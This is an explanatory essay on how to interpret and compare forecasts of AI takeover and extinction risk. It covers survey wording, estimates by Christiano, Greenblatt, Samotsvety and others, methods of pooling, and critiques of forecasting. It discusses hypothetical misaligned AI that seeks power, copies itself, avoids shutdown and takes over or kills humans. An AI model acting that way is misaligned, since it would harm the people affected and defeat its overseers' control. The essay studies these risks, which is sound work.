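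Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The survey asked some researchers for the year by which AI that can do every task would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and asked others how likely such AI was by certain years. The 50 percent point was 2040 in the first group's answers and 2057 in the second's. An estimate of the chance of takeover by 2040 could easily depend more on which way the question is asked than on any argument about misalignment.

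Definitions can also exclude most of what a person fears. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a lasting collapse of the economy or population to a tiny fraction of its present size. One reader objected that he did not expect a typical AI takeover to meet this definition, because he thought the economy would grow enormously and whoever held power would keep some humans alive. Someone certain of such a takeover could truthfully answer zero to the institute's question.

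Some of the forecasts also allow for future precautions, while others rule them out. A panel member who expects governments to restrict dangerous AI will give a lower probability of catastrophe for that reason. As one of Hanania's readers pointed out, such a forecast shouldn't be cited as evidence that regulation is unnecessary, because the forecaster may be counting on regulation. By contrast, respondents to a 2026 survey at Harvard University had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

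### Familiarity with the arguments

The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 listeners gave before and after the event. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before taking questions. The survey question was the main one from the AI Impacts survey, with the added assumption about AI companies and a choice of seven ranges instead of a free answer.

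The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. On average, people who had previously heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates by 12 percentage points, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

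Before Soares began, the audience's mean was already 34 percentage points above that of the AI researchers in 2023, and it rose only 6 more points during the event. Some of the 34-point gap must come from the added assumption and from progress in AI since 2023, but a good part probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk with that title. The 6-point rise is also hard to interpret, because the event had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, and people who answer the same question twice in one evening may guess what the speaker hopes to see.

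Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like power and self-preservation. The experts who were least concerned about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field found two broad outlooks among the experts. Some see AI as a tool people can control, while others see it as an agent people may not be able to control.

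The surveys give little support to the idea that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments. The newcomers at Harvard fit this explanation, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so concern may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. At Harvard, people who knew more about the topic gave similar estimates to the rest before the event and lower ones afterwards.

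### The disagreement that remains

Selection and wording can't fully explain why groups differ, because superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament answered the same question, discussed it for months and still disagreed. They may disagree partly about how AI progress works. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies building the most advanced models. Company researchers see systems that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take their views seriously, but people who expect explosive growth are also more likely to join those companies.

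The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to try to find the source of the disagreement. The worried participants were experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

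The strict definition of catastrophe was not the main reason for this gap. When the institute asked for the probability that more than 60 percent of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still far apart, at 32 percent and 1 percent. Ignorance of the other side's arguments is not a convincing explanation either, because the participants had explained their reasons to each other at length and neither group had moved much towards the other.

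The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best that could be answered by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find AI systems with dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the strongest cruxes would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about 1 point. If that is right, an incident like the Hugging Face attack is unlikely to bring the two sides together, even if it impresses people who have not yet formed an opinion.

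The groups were much closer when the deadline was a thousand years away. Sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and worried participants 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being by then. This event is broader than the one they had considered for 2100, so the longer deadline isn't the only reason their answers were closer. But the sceptics' answers show that many of them think AI could eventually go very badly. They expect the world to change slowly enough that a disaster this century is unlikely, and they would presumably think one by 2040 even less likely.

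## How can estimates of different events and dates be compared?

The estimates from Geoffrey Irving, Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger can't be compared directly, because they don't all describe the same event and Irving set no deadline. Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent, which he explains in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), and Hubinger put it at 10 percent or more. Greenblatt's 35 to 40 percent is the chance of a takeover that people might survive.

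The table lists these three estimates with six others. Two come from Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that pooled the answers of eleven members, most of whom had strong records on other questions.

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5% (over 10% from 2022) |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | No other catastrophe before advanced AI | 25% |
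| Samotsvety | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None | AGI by 2070 | 38% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | None | None stated | 22% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged | Ten years after powerful AI | None stated | 46% |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | 2036 | None stated | About 35% |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | AI takeover | 2040 | None | 35–40% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | None stated | Over 10% |
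| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | None stated | About 50% |

Some estimates can be compared without further assumptions because one event includes the other. Shlegeris gives a 35 percent probability of takeover by 2036, so his probability for 2040, Greenblatt's deadline, must be at least 35 percent. Carlsmith's original figures implied a 5.4 percent probability of takeover by 2070, so his probability for 2040 could not have been higher at the time. Extinction also counts as a takeover if AI systems kill everyone in the course of seizing control, so a takeover must be at least as likely as extinction of this kind.

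These are only limits. Converting an estimate into a single figure for a different event or date requires at least one more probability, which may be as uncertain as the original estimate.

### From takeover to deaths

Christiano's 2023 estimates, from *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, are detailed enough to show how three events overlap. He puts the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent, of which 15 points are for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7 are for a later takeover by the smarter systems that those AI systems build. He puts the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, of which 11 points come from takeovers and 9 from other causes.

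Adding Christiano's 22 percent for a takeover to his 20 percent for mass death would count the 11 points they share twice. His chance of a takeover, mass death or both is 22 + 9 = 31 percent. A takeover accounts for slightly less than half of the 46 percent he gave to an irreversibly damaged future. Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover, 35 to 40 percent, is about 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as Christiano's, even though Greenblatt's has a deadline and Christiano's doesn't. Comparing Greenblatt's estimate with the 46 percent instead would make Christiano seem the more pessimistic of the two.

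Christiano's estimates imply that most people would die in about half of AI takeovers. He gave an 11 percent chance that a takeover would kill most people within ten years of powerful AI, and a 22 percent chance of a takeover at any time. One reader pointed out that the share could be higher than half, because only the first estimate has a time limit. Christiano replied that he placed almost all of the takeover risk within those ten years, which makes 50 percent about right. He also asked people to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33 percent one day and 66 the next.

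He used to expect AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He gave no new percentage, but his earlier estimate of 22 percent may now be lower than the risk he sees.

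Greenblatt gave his own figures for deaths after a takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guessed that if misaligned AI systems take over, there is about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Multiplying this by his chance of a takeover by 2040 gives

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9 percent and 0.40 × 0.25 = 10 percent.

The 9 to 10 percent is the chance that a takeover happens by 2040 and leads to extinction, but the extinction itself need not happen by 2040. Greenblatt counted any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so if AI systems took over in 2039 and the last human died in 2330, that would be included.

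The two figures are also based on slightly different definitions. In the notes, Greenblatt excluded AI systems that a human group controls and systems that gain power through honest trade with people. Patel's looser question excluded neither, so the 25 percent might not apply to every case Greenblatt had in mind when he answered.

Greenblatt arrived at the 25 percent by considering three ways people might die. The largest risk is that AI systems expand their industry until the Earth is uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources these systems could eventually reach, so even a faint wish to do so might be enough. He thought it 85 percent likely that they would have such a wish and 20 percent likely that it would not be enough, perhaps because rival systems were competing too fiercely to slow down. That gives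 humans a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 percent chance of being spared for this reason. After allowing for stronger motives and for systems that don't want to expand quickly, he put extinction through industrial expansion at 15 percent. He added about 4 points for systems that actively want to kill people and about 5 for deaths in the struggle for power itself.

Many people could also die without extinction. Greenblatt estimated that about 35 percent of people would die in the 75 percent of takeovers that humanity survives, so the expected share of deaths is

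0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive. For a randomly chosen person, the chance of dying because of a takeover by 2040 is therefore 17.5 to 20 percent, roughly twice the chance of extinction. A reader who wants to know "Will this kill me?" needs the higher figure.

Other people would use a very different probability that a takeover leads to extinction. One reader who followed Greenblatt's reasoning put the chance that AI systems would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If survival depended entirely on that, extinction would follow 85 to 90 percent of takeovers, and Greenblatt's 35 to 40 percent chance of takeover would imply a 30 to 36 percent chance of extinction. The reader and Greenblatt could agree on the chance of a takeover and still differ by a factor of more than three on the chance of extinction.

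Working backwards from extinction to takeover can reveal such differences. If one takeover in four led to extinction, Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent would imply a chance of takeover above 40 percent, which is higher than Greenblatt's estimate and for an earlier date. Hubinger may instead think that a takeover is less likely but more likely to cause extinction, especially as his figure, reported by Axios, only covers people dying within the next decade, not within 300 years. For Irving's 50 percent, the same calculation gives a 200 percent chance of takeover, which is impossible. If Irving expects AI to kill everyone by taking over, he must think that at least half of all takeovers would end in extinction.

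### Adding and removing conditions

The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and a 38 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if somebody develops AGI by 2070. Future Matters, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future, at first made the easy mistake of dividing 25 by 38 and concluding that takeover made up about two thirds of the group's AI risk. The two figures can't be compared this way because only the second assumes that somebody develops AGI by 2070.

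Eli Lifland, who had collected the forecasts, pointed out that only the 38 percent assumed AGI. Imagine 100 futures, 25 of which end in a takeover. The group gave transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, an 81 percent chance of arriving by 2100. A takeover requires AI of roughly this kind, so all 25 takeovers are among the 81 futures that contain it. The probability of a takeover given such AI is

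0.25 / 0.81 = 0.31,

and 31 / 38 is about 82 percent. The newsletter now says "roughly four fifths".

The 81 percent is a better choice here than Samotsvety's other estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100, 73 percent, which would have raised the result to 90 percent. Both the 81 percent and the 25 percent are conditional on no other catastrophe happening first, so that condition cancels out in the division. The 73 percent includes futures in which, for example, a nuclear war prevents anyone from building AGI.

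The dates still don't match. The 38 percent estimate assumes AGI by 2070, while the 31 percent estimate also includes cases where advanced AI arrives in the 2090s, leaving little time for a takeover before 2100. If AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of a takeover is probably somewhat above 31 percent, so takeover may account for more than 82 percent of the group's risk.

Dividing one group average by another can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster gives AGI 100 percent and takeover 50 percent, while another gives AGI 50 percent and takeover 5 percent. Their conditional probabilities of takeover given AGI are 50 and 10 percent, which average 30 percent. Dividing their average for takeover, 27.5 percent, by their average for AGI, 75 percent, gives about 37 percent instead. Samotsvety's members gave answers on takeover ranging from 3 to 91.5 percent, so asking them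 directly for their conditional probabilities would have been the most reliable way to learn them.

### Changing the deadline

The simplest way to convert Samotsvety's 25 percent by 2100 into a figure for 2040 is to spread it evenly over the years. From 2026 to 2100 is 74 years, and 14 of them come before 2040:

0.25 × 14 / 74 = 0.047.

Another way is to assume the same risk in every year that begins without a takeover. The chance of avoiding one until 2100 is 75 percent, so the chance of a takeover by 2040 is 1 − 0.75^(14/74), or 5.3 percent. Both methods give about 5 percent.

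Both methods assume that a takeover is at least as likely in 2027 as in 2077. That would be reasonable for asteroid strikes, but nearly everyone who worries about an AI takeover expects the danger to begin when AI becomes powerful enough, and some expect it to fall again once people have either solved the problem or lost control. The chance of a takeover by 2040 therefore depends mostly on the chance of AGI by then.

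In September 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. If takeovers happen soon after AGI, the chance of one by 2042 is about 0.32 × 0.31 = 10 percent. Spreading the 25 percent evenly from 2022 to 2100 would give only 6.4 percent by 2042.

An even spread can also give too high a figure. In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, Liron Shapira interviewed Helps, a science educator whose P(doom) is 70 percent by 2100 but only 5 percent by 2040. Spreading the 70 percent evenly over the years to 2100 would put 13 percent before 2040. Helps thinks that if AI becomes able to kill everyone, there is about a 95 percent chance that it will, so his two figures must differ because of when he expects AI to gain this ability. Dividing each figure by 0.95 gives about a 5 percent chance of such AI by 2040 and a 74 percent chance by 2100. Helps was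 impressed by current AI but considered it a long way from "playing the universe like a video game".

In the same interview, Shapira mentioned Metaculus, a public forecasting website where the estimate for AGI was 2032. That is a year before Greenblatt's median for AI that beats every human at every job. The next table compares a forecaster who expects AGI around then with one who, like Helps, thinks it will probably come after 2040. Both accept Samotsvety's estimates of an 81 percent chance of advanced AI by 2100 and a 31 percent chance of a takeover if it arrives. Their probabilities of AGI by 2040 are invented.

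| Forecaster | AGI by 2040 | Takeover by 2040 | Takeover by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI early | 75% | 23% | 25% |
| Expects AGI late | 15% | 5% | 25% |

The two forecasters give the same probability of takeover by 2100, but one gives a probability five times as high as the other's for 2040. Spreading the risk evenly over the years gives nearly the right 2040 estimate for the late forecaster, but only by coincidence.

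In the table, a takeover is assumed to follow AGI almost at once. If it came five years after AGI, only AGI that arrived by 2035 could lead to a takeover by 2040. If the early forecaster gave AGI by 2035 a 60 percent chance, her estimate for a takeover by 2040 would fall from 23 to 19 percent. AGI is also assumed to be equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If an early arrival left too little time for alignment research, the gap between the two forecasters' estimates would be wider.

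The same method can show where Greenblatt and Samotsvety disagree. If Greenblatt gives powerful AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2040, as assumed earlier, then his probability of a takeover given its arrival is 44 to 50 percent, about one and a half times Samotsvety's 31 percent. The 80 percent is two and a half times the 32 percent chance that Samotsvety gave for arrival by 2042. Together, these differences explain why his overall estimate of 35 to 40 percent is about four times the 10 percent calculated from Samotsvety's forecasts. The disagreement about when AI will arrive accounts for more of the gap than the disagreement about how dangerous it will be. Samotsvety made its forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and any members who now expect AGI sooner would be closer to Greenblatt's estimate even if their view of the danger hasn't changed.

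Shlegeris's estimate runs to 2036 and Greenblatt's to 2040, and even over those four years the comparison depends on how the risk is assumed to change. If the yearly risk behind Shlegeris's 35 percent stayed the same after 2036, the chance of a takeover by 2040 would be 1 − 0.65^(14/10), or 45 percent. If he thinks most of the danger will have passed by 2036, his figure for 2040 could be as low as 36 or 37 percent, which is within Greenblatt's range.

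A deadline can also change by accident. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after Hubinger gave his figure for the next decade, and seems to have moved his deadline from 2036 to 2030 without lowering the probability. Spreading the 10 percent evenly over the decade would give about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Hubinger considered present models a low risk and was worried about superintelligence, so his figure for 2030 might well be lower still.

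### Pooling several answers

Combining estimates makes sense only when they answer the same question. The nine figures in the opening table average about 30 percent, but that average is not the probability of any one event, because the figures describe different events. Carlsmith and the reviewers of his report all estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, so their answers can be combined. Five of those estimates are 0.4 percent (Garfinkel), 2 percent (Wallace), 5 percent (Carlsmith), 30 percent (Lifland) and 77 percent (Soares).

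Their mean is 23 percent and their median 5 percent. A third method is the geometric mean of odds. To use it, convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 30 percent becomes 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429. Then multiply the five odds and take the fifth root:

(0.0040 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.429 × 3.35)^(1/5) ≈ 0.091.

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.091 / 1.091, or 8.3 percent. Samotsvety used a version of this method that first removes the highest and lowest answers.

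The last column of the table shows what happens if David Thorstad's 0.00002 percent joins the other five.

| Method | Five answers | With Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23% | 19% |
| Median | 5% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| The same without the highest and lowest answers | 7.2% | 3.6% |

The mean of the five answers depends mostly on the high ones. Lifland and Soares contribute 107 of the 114.4 percentage points in the sum. If Garfinkel had said 0.004 percent instead of 0.4, the mean would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

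The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness in this example, because a single tiny answer can pull it down far. If Thorstad had said 0.1 percent instead of 0.00002 percent, the result for all six would have been 4.1 percent instead of 1.0, yet few people could give good reasons for choosing between those two answers on such a question. One answer of exactly zero would reduce the result to zero, whatever everyone else thought. Removing the extremes helps, but it ignores two people who may have thought hard about their answers.

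The median is the hardest to distort, but it ignores how far apart the estimates are. If Soares had said 31 percent instead of 77, the median of the five estimates would still be 5 percent.

The best method depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of the five understands the situation correctly, the others are badly wrong, and nobody can tell who is right, then the mean is the right choice because it gives each view a one in five chance of being correct. If all five are making noisy guesses from much the same evidence, their errors should partly cancel out, and the median or the geometric mean of odds is more sensible. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed mainly about whether alignment is hard, which looks more like the first case. That favours the mean, which is higher than the figure the typical reviewer gave.

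The choice of forecasters can affect an estimate as much as the method does. Before joining Samotsvety, six of its eleven forecasters had been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of the world's most important problems. The other five had a pooled estimate of 14 percent for a takeover by 2100, compared with 25 percent for all eleven. Yet they gave transformative AI by 2100 a slightly higher probability, 86 percent instead of 81. Their probability of a takeover given transformative AI was 0.14 / 0.86 = 16 percent, about half that of the whole group.

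Pooling estimates can also count the same opinion twice. Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report and helped to found Samotsvety. Most of the group's forecasters had at least read the report, which they discussed section by section over several weeks. An average of the estimates from Carlsmith, Lifland and Samotsvety would therefore contain much less information than an average of three independent estimates.

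## How far can these numbers be trusted, and what are they good for?

Pooling estimates can cancel out the errors of individual forecasters, but not errors they all share. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think all estimates of existential risk from AI share an error, because nobody has a sound method for producing such estimates. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and republished it in 2026, when P(doom) was widely covered in the news. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of a number no one can justify, but not to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel.

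### No past cases, no theory and no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts about AI cannot be supported by similar past cases, a reliable theory or a forecaster's record of being right. People would ask for such evidence if the two announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years.

Statisticians call a set of similar past cases a reference class. For AI risk, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

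Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no reference class is exactly right. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, gives the example of Greece, which seemed about to leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but forecasters could still look at failed negotiations or at states that had withdrawn from other agreements. Forecasters can make similar comparisons for AI, but the answer depends heavily on which comparison they choose. Chimpanzees lost out to a cleverer species, but shareholders often keep control of managers who know far more about the business than they do. Past cases can therefore give reasons for worry or hope, but forecasters can't use them to choose between an estimate of 4 percent and one of 40 percent.

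A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Researchers have no comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and AI systems will behave. Carlsmith calculates his estimate from six premises, but he had to judge the probability of each one himself.

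Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record could reveal whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even when the true probability is one in a million. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

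This makes the problem look worse than it is. The two imaginary forecasters predict different events, and most of those events aren't rare, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. A direct test would need far fewer forecasts. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If 1 percent is right, the chance that none happens is

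0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percent, so if none does, the forecaster has probably been exaggerating.

But 300 forecasts about earthquakes and coups would only test a person's judgement of those events. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, we would not believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted an alien landing. This objection is much harder to answer, and it applies to Greenblatt's estimate of 35 to 40 percent as well as to very small probabilities.

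The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her book *Prophecy*, as quoted in The Irish Times, that the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, but if we were clueless, we would have no reason to prefer low figures to high ones.

### Deciding without a number

People who refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide what to do about it. A government that leaves AI companies alone is acting as if the risk were too small to justify interfering, even if no official has said how small. Stating a number at least lets other people challenge it.

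Molly Hickman of Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can keep track of who predicts AI progress well, and that they can complement scenarios and predictions in words. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's AI models, but it works less well for forecasts of a takeover, because there may be no one left afterwards to check who was right.

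Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. Better protection of power grids against cyberattacks would presumably qualify, because criminals attack them too. One reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be useful if the risk turned out to be high. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That claim requires comparing the risk with and without restrictions, which is the kind of judgement they say nobody can make reliably. They promised to argue for it in a later essay, but it would have to rest on the same sort of evidence as the estimates they reject.

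Their argument about legitimacy is stronger. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For instance, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would hurt companies and researchers, who could fairly ask for a better justification than a guess. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

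However, the public hasn't agreed to the risk either. Véliz compared technology executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who gambled more with other people's money than with their own. If building superintelligence is like storing explosives in a block of flats, the people who want to build it should have to show that it is safe. Who bears the burden of proof depends partly on how dangerous the activity is, so an argument about that burden can't replace an estimate of the danger. It does give officials a good reason to demand an explanation with every number. In his interview with Patel, Greenblatt explained the scenario but not the number, which would meet only part of that demand.

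### How forecasts from 2022 turned out

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated these risks and also answered questions about the near future, so their accuracy on the near-term questions can be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

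Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends will continue. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would also be correct for AI takeover every time until a takeover happened.

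Both groups expected much less progress in AI than there was. The table shows the probability they gave to the results AI systems achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
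| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Although pessimistic about some technologies, the participants were too optimistic about others. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

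The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but this is probably only modest evidence for trusting their higher estimates of extinction risk. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which comes from dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the ratios. But they probably weren't independent, because language models that improve faster than expected will do so on many tests at once. If the results count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

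The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, but all the correlations were close to zero. This isn't conclusive, because the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen, nuclear weapons and other subjects, and a person's judgement of AI might matter more for AI risk than their overall score. Still, the result gives no support for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent simply because superforecasters are good at forecasting.

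Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. Most of the people who overestimated progress led AI companies, and they overestimated it only slightly. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months. This doesn't prove that they have better judgement, since people who always expect rapid progress will look accurate during any period of rapid progress.

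*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, discusses two explanations for why good forecasters underestimated AI progress. The first is bad luck: if all AI abilities tend to improve together, several years of underestimates may amount to one unlucky forecast, and good forecasters will do better later. The second is that their usual method, starting with how often something has happened before and adjusting slightly for the present, doesn't suit AI. People who reasoned from a general idea, such as that larger models keep getting better, did better on AI. If the second explanation is right, it matters a great deal for takeover forecasts, because AI has never taken over the world and the usual method would therefore start from zero.

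A forecaster who expected AI to advance more slowly than it did has probably also put the risk of takeover by 2040 too low. But the test scores don't show whether she was right about how dangerous AGI would be. An AI that wins a gold medal in mathematics might do exactly what its developers want, and someone who predicted the medal might be badly wrong about the AI's aims.

Skill on short-term questions may also fail to carry over because nobody has had feedback on takeover forecasts. People who forecast elections or prices find out within months whether they were right, and can correct bad habits. The next large group of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The answers will show how well the forecasters did over eight years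 instead of three, but mostly on questions about what AI can do.

### Percentages and odds

People's estimates of a risk can depend as much on the format they use as on what they know about it. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that were orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage.

One likely reason is that very small risks are awkward to express as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1 percent because it is the smallest whole number above zero. If asked to complete "1 in ..." instead, the same person can easily write a million, which makes the risk 10,000 times smaller. Most people have no settled opinion about which figure is right, so their answer depends partly on the format of the question.

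This is a serious problem for polls that report a low percentage as the public's view of extinction. It is less of a problem for Greenblatt's estimate of 35 percent, or roughly 1 in 3, because he would be very unlikely to switch to 1 in 3,000 if asked for odds. His figure could still be far too high, but not because he had too few small numbers to choose from.

### Why ordinary scoring fails for a takeover

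Forecasters usually learn how good they are from a scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one person gives a takeover by 2040 a probability of 35 percent and another gives it 1 percent. If no takeover happens, their scores will be

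0.35² = 0.1225 and 0.01² = 0.0001.

If one does happen, they will be 0.4225 and 0.9801, though probably nobody will bother to calculate them.

If 2040 passes without a takeover, that will reveal little about whose estimate was better. The first person gave this outcome a 65 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent, so it would favour the second by only 0.99 / 0.65, or about 1.5 to 1. A single event can't show whether a 35 percent forecast of takeover was reasonable, and governments have to make decisions before the outcome is known.

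Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage people to exaggerate. Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates in mind does best to report the higher end. This isn't quite right, because the best answer is the average of the range, as their own footnote explains. Someone who finds 0.1, 1 and 10 percent equally plausible should report 3.7 percent. That is well above the middle value of 1 percent, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the probability at which they should consider a bet fair.

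One way to avoid the long wait is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. Researchers hope that each forecaster will expect the others to look carefully for the truth, and will therefore look for it too as the best way to predict their answers. In a test on the effects of COVID-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The 2022 tournament used it for its long-range questions.

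The method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for AI risk. There may be too little evidence for effort to help, and a participant in a new tournament could repeat the institute's published medians with small changes. The estimates might then become more similar without becoming more accurate.

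Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that others don't have. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has seen alarming results that she isn't allowed to discuss, and believes the risk is 30 percent. If she expects everyone else to say 1 percent, she will score better by saying 1 percent than by giving her real estimate. Her forecast would then leave out the information an outsider would most like to have.

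### Forecasting smaller disasters

The other substitute is to ask about harms more likely to happen in time for people to learn from them. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in which leading AI models do the forecasting. According to the institute, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. The models repeat this every week, so the forecasts can change with the news. They also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

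Tim Harford writes in the *Financial Times* that the levels of harm range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. He reports that the models' estimates of the chance of AI causing a disaster at the most severe level were less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, was 8.5 percent by 2050.

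These figures are broadly similar to the median expert forecasts of 0.3 and 2 percent from the Forecasting Research Institute's human panel. The institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), contrasts the experts' numbers with a 25 percent chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei. But Amodei's figure also covered outcomes other than extinction, so part of the gap comes from comparing different events.

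AIRO's forecasts for lower levels of harm can reveal errors that its forecasts for the highest level can't. If the models' forecasts give an AI-caused disaster with a thousand deaths a 10 percent chance each year, and three happen in the next four years, something in those forecasts is clearly wrong. Because querying the models repeatedly costs little, the institute can also ask about many levels of harm and many dates, and check whether the answers contradict each other.

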